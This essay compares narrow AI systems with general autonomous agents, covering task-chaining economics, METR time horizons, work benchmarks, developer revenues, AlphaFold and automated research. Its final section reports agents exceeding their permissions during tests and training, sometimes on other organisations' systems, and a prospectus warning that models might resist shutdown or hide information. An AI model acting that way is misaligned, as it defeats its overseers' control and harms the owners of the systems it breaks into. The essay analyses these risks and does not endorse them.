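Here p is the share of the time that automation affects, and s is how many times faster the work in that share gets done. If narrow systems do the first four steps instantly, p is 0.8 and the staff's time falls from 40 hours to 8, a factor of five. Better systems for those steps can't raise that factor. If staff spend a tenth of the time those steps used to take on checking the systems' output, the job takes 11.2 hours and the factor is 3.6.

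Each hour saved raises output more when fewer hours of work remain. If a set of accounts takes 40 staff hours to close, saving four lets the same staff close 11% more sets, but once only eight hours remain, saving four lets them close twice as many.

This ratio can exaggerate the case for a general agent, though, because the shop needs only one set of October accounts. Suppose a clerk earns $25 an hour for the first 32 hours of work and an accountant earns $60 an hour for the remaining 8. The narrow systems save up to $800 a month. A general agent that did everything else perfectly would save another $480, which is less than the narrow systems already save.

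The ratio matters more where faster work produces more output. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of high-speed share trading in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

### Chains of steps and the cost of hand-offs

Amdahl's law treats the automated steps as separate from the rest. The economists Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence in which the choice for one step affects its neighbours. A person can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row while the person checks only the last one, an arrangement they call an AI chain. The expected human time for a chain is

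t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. If the chain fails, the worker runs it again.

This table shows one of their examples, taking the unit of time as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with checking | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
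| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company chooses the faster method for each step separately, a person does the first two and the AI does the third, which takes 35.4 minutes in total. If the AI does all three as a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time, so the worker has to check about four attempts. But each check takes only four minutes, so the total is 15.6 minutes.

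The example suggests that a single gap in a collection of narrow systems can add a lot of time to a job. If no system exists for the second step, a person has to interrupt the automated chain to do it, and the job takes 35.4 minutes again. A general agent that gets the second step right only 30% of the time would cut that by more than half.

However, the calculation assumes that running the AI costs nothing, that its failures are independent, and that the worker can recognise a failed chain from the final output. In the shop's accounts, a profit figure that is $9,000 too high looks much like a correct one, so errors that accumulate along a chain are more dangerous there than in a job where the final result clearly works or fails.

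The order of the steps matters too. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a job has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2.

Dividing a job among workers also requires hand-offs, which take time because someone must explain what has been done and prepare it for the next person. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A lower-paid worker could do it, but fetching and instructing one would cost more than it saved. In a numerical example with three tasks, giving each task to a different worker costs 9 units if hand-offs take no time and 18.5 if they do. Combining the first two tasks in one job is then cheapest, at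 18, even though it requires a worker with both sets of skills.

Software can pass files faster than people can, but a general agent that does both steps keeps the context, such as why the shop delayed a refund. However, Demirer and colleagues point out that AI could make hand-offs easier by summarising the work and drafting its documentation. They do not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

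Chains were still short in their data, which combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with lists of tasks for more than 850 occupations. Steps done by AI were next to each other more often than chance would explain, but the average run was only 1.45 steps, and 1.16 in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The order of tasks within each occupation was a language model's guess, and the results are associations, so they don't prove that chaining caused the pattern. Runs this short suggest that people mostly used AI for single steps, and specialists can compete for those.

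### Why the remaining work favours agents

Gwern argues that AI systems which choose their own actions will outperform "tool AIs", which only give people information to act on. He argues that people slow the process down and that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. A program that learns from 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will mostly learn to answer "dog", but if it can request more photos, it can ask for cats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in the human games.

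Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Training an agent can also take much more computing power. Large language models are a partial counterexample because they acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, although developers now also train them to act.

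Most of this argument supports autonomy rather than generality, since a refund agent could also choose to practise on the cases it finds hardest. Generality helps when nobody knows in advance which actions a job will need. To find the missing $3,400, an agent has to guess a cause, check it against the records, and guess again if they don't confirm it. The search might lead to the payroll, a refund or a supplier's contract, and an agent that can open only one of these may never find the answer.

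In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems capable of agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans to reach a goal, using a model of how the world works. He puts the most weight on its usefulness. Creating a profitable product or running a scientific experiment seems to require such planning, especially in unfamiliar conditions with little room for trial and error.

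Carlsmith also argues that many useful tasks, perhaps most, lack large amounts of training data. Developers may find it more efficient to train one system that can learn a new task from very few examples than to automate each task separately. The best way to build that system may be to train a planner with a broad understanding of the world. Customers would then get planning whether or not they wanted it. Similarly, he says, if the cheapest wood is flammable, demand for tables creates an incentive to make flammable ones.

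He also thinks planning could appear unintentionally in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text, because planning helps with many tasks.

Carlsmith warns that people have a poor record of guessing which abilities AI will need for a task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of events that driving might seem to require. He also describes how separate modules could do a chief executive's planning. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide the chosen plan into tasks. The need for planning therefore doesn't prove that companies need a single general agent.

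His point about scarce data is stronger evidence for generality. An AI system can learn how to record gift cards from a paragraph of instructions only if it already understands shops, debts and accounting. AI systems currently get that understanding from broad training. The modules in his example would also need much of that understanding, since judging whether an unfamiliar plan is legal takes wide knowledge.

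### Leaving the gaps to people

The shop can keep paying its accountant. Eight hours a month at $60 an hour costs $5,760 a year, while a narrow system for gift cards alone might cost $60,000 to build. For rare tasks, a person is therefore much cheaper than another narrow system, and a general agent has to compete with the person's wages.

Carlsmith sees an advantage in dividing work this way, because people can check what the separate systems do. But he expects pressure towards full automation as people become the slowest part of the process. Gwern describes how this happened in chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs. The players at first chose most of the moves, later picked among the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Keeping accounts differs from chess because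 the goal isn't fixed. The accountant may know about the loan application before anyone has told the software. But an accountant who no longer matches payments may also get worse at noticing when something looks wrong.

A company can also redesign its work so fewer odd cases arise. The shop could pay refunds on the day it approves them, accept invoices only in a standard format, and refuse to change the report until the close is finished. If these rules reduced the remaining work from eight hours to four, staff time would fall tenfold overall without a general agent.

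The hand-off model supports this approach, because hand-offs are easier once one worker has finished something self-contained. A company can put the boundaries between its narrow systems at those points. Demirer and colleagues also find that the benefits of better AI can come in jumps, when a company reorganises its work to use longer chains. But redesign also has drawbacks. If the shop refuses to change its report when the bank asks for different figures, it may not get the loan.

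### How long a task general agents can finish

A third objection to relying on general agents is that they still fail too often. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR has skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to the time people need for it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

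Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 12 hours. At an 80% success rate, the task length fell to about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's data. The 70-minute figure is a better guide to how much work a company can hand over without reviewing it, though even at that length one job in five fails.

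METR's estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

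In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

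This unevenness matters because a program can check most software tasks, so each could have its own reward. A long time horizon on those tasks is weaker evidence that an agent can trace an unexplained difference or decide how to respond to the bank.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest that models have shorter time horizons on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster.

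OpenAI's agents are improving quickly, however. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports the company's own estimates that, between March and October 2026, the share of tasks agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success still depended heavily on the kind of work. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

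### Tests based on paid work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares three other benchmarks that cover work outside software. The scores are the best as of February 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

| Test | Tasks | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or multimedia | 29 hours | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
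| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had paid for on the freelance website Upwork, at an average price of $600. For one project, the freelancer made a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Experts compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good. The 4% may understate what models could do, because some of them had to work without standard programs such as Photoshop. But the researchers had improved the software and extended the time limit before they tested the leading models.

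For GDPval, OpenAI had experts write tasks based on jobs in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts, working without a fixed answer key, compare the AI's work with a professional's. They preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work 60% of the time and called it a tie 14% of the time.

These scores differ so much partly because GDPval's tasks are shorter and mostly involve research and writing, which current models do better than video or 3D design. In both tests, the model receives all the instructions at the start and delivers its work once. No client changes the goal halfway through, and the model doesn't have to fit its work into a company's other processes. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and half-finished projects, but its instructions are also complete.

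GDPval therefore mostly tests well-defined tasks, which a developer could also train specialists to do. A high score is evidence that general models can compete for the first 32 hours of work on the shop's accounts, but much weaker evidence about the last eight. Brand and Burnham expect that people would still do the planning, delegating and checking even if models scored perfectly on these tests.

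An unreliable agent can still reduce that work if checking is quick. Suppose the accountant lets a general agent try the last eight hours of work first, and it gets 46% right, the rate OpenAI reports for its two-to-four-hour research tasks. If checking takes one hour and the accountant redoes the rest by hand, the work takes 5.3 hours instead of eight. Together with the narrow systems, this reduces the original 40 hours by a factor of 7.5 instead of five. If checking takes four hours, the total is 8.3 hours, which is longer than doing the work without the agent.

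## Economic and strategic value

Developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI to sell it widely, make scientific discoveries, speed up AI research, make later systems safer and gain an advantage over rivals. These aims go beyond small but profitable uses such as closing a shop's accounts faster. Narrow systems could serve some of the aims much better than others, so they have to pass Hubinger's performance test separately for each.

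### Revenue from general and specialised models

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year. The quarterly figure comes from papers the company filed before selling shares to the public, and such figures usually aren't fully audited.

OpenAI has not published its accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its annualised revenue (usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier. Revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Earlier reports had put the September figure at $70 billion, but an anonymous source quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below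 earlier estimate* (2026) said that figure came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's way of counting revenue.

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI has more revenue depends on how they count sales made through cloud companies such as Amazon. Anthropic includes these sales and OpenAI doesn't. They were about half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If that share hasn't changed, excluding them would cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to about $8.5 billion, less than the $10 billion that an anonymous source gave for OpenAI in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

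Companies that sell specialised models are much smaller. Two of the most successful are ElevenLabs, which sells models that produce speech, and Suno, which sells a music generator.

| Company | Product | Revenue per year | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General models | $68 billion | July to September 2026 | Company filing, one quarter times four |
| OpenAI | General models | $50 billion | November 2026 | Press report, unaudited |
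| OpenAI | General models | $20 billion | Start of 2026 | Press report, unaudited |
| ElevenLabs | Speech models | $330 million | End of 2025 | Company statement, unaudited |
| Suno | Music generator | $200 million | November 2025 | Company statement, unaudited |

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was about 60 times that of ElevenLabs, which specialises in speech. Sixty specialised companies of that size would together have matched OpenAI's revenue, but few single tasks have a market as large as speech.

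A company needs more than a general model to earn this much. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, although several of them sell capable general models.

Narrow systems can also earn far more as part of a larger business. Meta reported about $160 billion of advertising revenue for 2024, more than the latest revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It chooses ads using models that predict whether a person will click or buy, and these predictions serve much the same purpose as a reward model's score. Meta's audience of billions probably accounts for most of this revenue, but its business shows that a narrow prediction can be extremely valuable when a company makes it billions of times a day.

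### How much of the revenue comes from coding

Much of Anthropic's income comes from coding. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites an estimate by the tracking firm TickerTrends that Claude Code was earning $14.35 billion a year in late July 2026. Unnamed sources put the company's total at about $65 billion, which would make Claude Code's share 22%. Coding as a whole probably brings in more. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that Anthropic earns most of its money by selling access to its models, which some buyers use to run their own coding tools.

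Business users who don't use Claude for coding pay much less, averaging under $75 a month according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Ten million of them would bring in less than $9 billion a year.

A specialist could try to take the coding market, since tests can grade code and public projects supply practice tasks. But general models have stayed ahead of small coding specialists on accuracy, and repairing payroll software requires some knowledge of payroll. A coding specialist would also have little else to sell once most programmers had a tool. TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code's revenue grew only 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August, after growing more than fivefold between February and June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for it is nearly saturated. Anthropic,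 however, has already used the models behind Claude Code to expand into agents for office work.

Developers of general systems seem to grow partly by selling more kinds of work to the same customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as they did a year earlier. Some of that increase is surely from more coding, but the share of its large customers using both its developer platform and at least one of its applications also rose from about 30% to more than 50% in nine months. A company that sells only a refund agent can't expand this way, because each customer has a limited number of refunds to process.

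Consumers are probably even harder for specialists to win. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A person might pay for one assistant that helps with homework, recipes and tax letters, but is unlikely to subscribe to a separate assistant for each.

Developers of general models are also moving into the high-volume work that best suits specialists. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for tasks such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. The same cut would lower the general agent's cost in the earlier refund example from 6 cents a case to 3.6. A $60,000 specialist that costs 0.2 cents a case would need about 1.8 million cases to pay for itself,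 instead of one million.

General developers can still lose money despite high revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to press reports of its investor presentation. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it returned to an operating loss, of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing. A specialist company needs far fewer customers to survive, so narrow systems can be good businesses even if they never earn the revenue that general developers are counting on.

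### Scientific discovery

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow system can be very valuable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment.

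It did not learn from people's preferences. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues describe training it mainly on known structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The main penalty in training compares the predicted position of each atom with its real position:

penalty = average over all i and j of min(dᵢⱼ, 10)

To calculate the penalty, the program lines up the prediction with the real protein at amino acid i, then measures the distance dᵢⱼ between the predicted and real positions of atom j in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Each distance is capped at 10, so if three atoms are 1, 2 and 40 ångströms out of place, the penalty is (1 + 2 + 10) / 3, or about 4.3. Without the cap it would be 14.3, and one badly placed atom would dominate the training. DeepMind used the cap in most but not all of the training.

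The computing was cheap by current standards. DeepMind reported using the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, 200 processors would cost about $200,000 for three weeks. Replacing the data would cost far more. The archive's US operator estimates a cost of about $100,000 per structure, which comes to about $17 billion for the roughly 170,000 structures DeepMind used. Public funding had already paid for them over several decades. A developer who wants to repeat this success in another science has to find a field with a similar archive or pay for the experiments.

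AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, so a biologist can ignore the doubtful parts. This serves the same purpose as Hubinger's halting rule, but the user still gets the rest of the structure.

By 2022, DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted protein structures for free, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind earned little of the value of this work as revenue. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold's successors to design drugs. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if their projects met certain goals. Less than 3% of the possible total was guaranteed because predicting a structure is only an early step in developing a drug. Researchers still have to choose which protein to target, check that the drug is not poisonous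 and test it on patients.

General agents may take over more of those other steps, such as reading papers and planning experiments, and they can use AlphaFold as a tool. So in science, a narrow system can be more valuable than a general one for a particular problem and can make the general one more useful. AlphaFold is weaker evidence for narrow reward modelling, because biologists could compare its predictions with measured structures, while no one has a comparable archive of correct answers for deciding which disease to study next.

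### Automated AI research

A system that speeds up AI research could help its owner with every other aim. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* summarises several measures from Anthropic's filing of how far this has gone. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Over the three months to September, code contributed per engineer per day averaged more than 45 times its 2024 level. Since April, the value of the company's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, has exceeded its staff costs each month, excluding pay in shares.

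None of these figures measures research progress. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define what counts as a contribution or disclose how much of the generated code people had to correct. Anthropic also says that third parties have not verified several of its internal measures. Valuing internal use at customer prices measures how much the staff use Claude, so repeating a useless experiment raises the total. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so reporting that Claude writes a high share of its code helps advertise the product.

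Even if the figures are accurate, research speeds up by much less than coding. If writing code took 40% of a research project's time and Claude reduced that to nothing, the project would go 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Anthropic also increased its headcount by about 170% in the year to September, which suggests it still has plenty of work for people, though not all of the new staff do research.

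Much of the work of AI development can be divided into narrow tasks. Business Standard lists running experiments, producing training data, automating evaluations and safety audits, and writing and reviewing code. Drexler expected developers to automate such tasks one at a time. OpenAI's agents succeed far more often at some research tasks than at others, which suggests the tasks differ enough for specialized systems to help with some of them.

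Two Google DeepMind systems have made progress on research tasks that have a clear score. AlphaTensor, from 2022, was a specialist that searched for ways to multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps, a calculation that AI models perform constantly. For four-by-four grids, it reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47, but only in arithmetic limited to the digits 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, used general language models to write and revise programs, which an automatic grader scored. It found a method with 48 multiplications that also works for ordinary numbers. DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

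AlphaEvolve's narrow graders were clearly useful, but a general model proposed the ideas and people chose the problems. Choosing problems is the hardest part to give to a narrow system, because a developer can reward a faster program within minutes but may not know for a year whether a new research direction was good. General models also did badly at this kind of work in METR's tests.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is for each Claude to help build the next, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. If Anthropic is right, a developer that refused to use general agents in research could lose its lead and so also fail Hubinger's training test. Narrow systems could recover some of the lost speed, and each better base model would improve all of them. No published experiment compares narrow systems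 with general agents on a whole research programme.

### Help with alignment research

Hubinger gives three ways a safe and competitive AI system could reduce the danger from AI. It could show others how to build such a system, give its owners an advantage that they use to reduce the risk, or help with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

He thinks a system trained only on science and engineering does badly at the second. Its safety depends on never thinking about people, so its developers can't ask it to study what people want from AI. It might even make things worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be safe. He suggests concentrating on projects such as simulating a human brain in a computer, but is unsure whether this would work or help.

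Narrow reward modelling does not have this restriction. A developer could train one system to find prompts that make a model misbehave and another to look for errors in safety tests. The first system is fairly easy to reward, because a checker can often detect the misbehaviour.

New ideas about alignment are much harder to reward. A system trained on a reward model of researchers' choices between pairs of written proposals might learn to write proposals that sound convincing but fail later. Hubinger describes this problem for a related method that trains on human approval. People notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but the method looks more useful than it is when failures take a long time to appear. A general agent trained on the same judgements would have the same weakness. It may be better at connecting ideas from different fields, although there is little evidence for this.

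### Military and geopolitical advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its owner could impose its will on everyone else. Hubinger thinks the gains from scientific systems could provide one, and that the owner could then afford to spend heavily on making more general AI safe.

A commenter on Hubinger's overview graded the proposals on their ability to take over the world and rated narrow reward modelling "high", based on an impression rather than a calculation. The commenter later explained that the proposal leaves important problems unsolved, including how to model the real world well enough, and that this left room for optimism. The rating therefore applies to a version of narrow reward modelling that nobody knows how to build.

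Narrow systems already have military uses. In a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI pilot from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It had learned in a simulator, with rewards based on the result of each fight. The contest gave it perfect information about its opponent's position, which is much more than a real pilot has. Still, such a system could be very useful to an air force even if it did nothing else.

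Armed forces also want general models. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon this year over agreements on military use (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). General models are attractive for work such as combining intelligence reports with supply plans and diplomatic messages, because the mix changes with each crisis.

Some tasks that need general ability don't need an autonomous agent. Drexler expected leaders to keep control of strategy, and Hubinger, discussing another proposal, notes that keeping a person in charge adds little burden when there are only a few important decisions. Narrow systems might handle much of the faster tactical work, such as coordinating thousands of drones. The case for a general autonomous agent is strongest where decisions are varied and too numerous for people to review, as in running a large cyber defence.

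In the long run, national power also depends on economic growth and the speed of research. If general agents are much better at either, a country that uses only narrow systems will eventually fall behind, even if its AI fighter pilots and drug-design models are the best in the world.

### What agents' unauthorised actions cost

General autonomous agents also create problems that are hard to see in a price per case. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their permissions during tests and training, sometimes on other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

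OpenAI shelved the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can also lead the agent to work around restrictions.

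Safety concerns have also affected OpenAI's finances. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited them in September when he called selling shares to the public "ill-advised", according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI has put off the sale until 2027.

No public figure exists for what the shelved model cost. If it would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10% for three months, from a base of $50 billion a year, the delay would cost $1.25 billion in sales. That is about twice the estimated $600 million for training ten thousand narrow systems with AI labels. Those systems would not have fully replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, since they couldn't do all of its work. But a few delays of this size would make the extra cost of separate training look less important.

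A customer can include the risk of incidents in the earlier break-even rule. Suppose a general refund agent does something outside its job once in 100,000 cases, and each incident costs $2,000 to fix. That adds two cents to the average cost of a case. If a specialist never does this and also saves one cent per case in running costs, it repays its $60,000 after 2 million cases instead of 6 million. This result depends heavily on assuming the specialist causes no such incidents. A shop could remove much of the difference by giving the general agent access only to the refund system and limiting how much it can pay out.

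Separate systems also make a pause less disruptive. If one model handles refunds, contracts and accounts, withdrawing it stops all three, whereas withdrawing a faulty refund agent stops only refunds. This advantage shrinks if the specialists share a base model and the fault originated there.

If the whole industry slowed down, specialists would have more time to recover their costs. The refund agent that lost its lead after six months had recovered only $15,000 of its $60,000 cost. With another year before a better general model arrived, it would have recovered $45,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, so specialists may not get the extra time.

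So far, the incidents have not driven customers or investors away from general agents. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models might resist being shut down or hide information, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that investors still valued the company at around $1.5 trillion when it went public in November, and that the share price rose 17% on the first day. Investors may be underestimating the risk, or they may expect much of the harm to fall on others, such as companies whose systems an agent breaks into.

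OpenAI responded by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, its most capable new model, while continuing to sell others. Weeks later, it released GPT-6.1 Terra, its cheap model for invoices and data entry. A developer worried about unauthorised actions can therefore sell a less capable general model, or give it fewer permissions, without training a separate system for each task.
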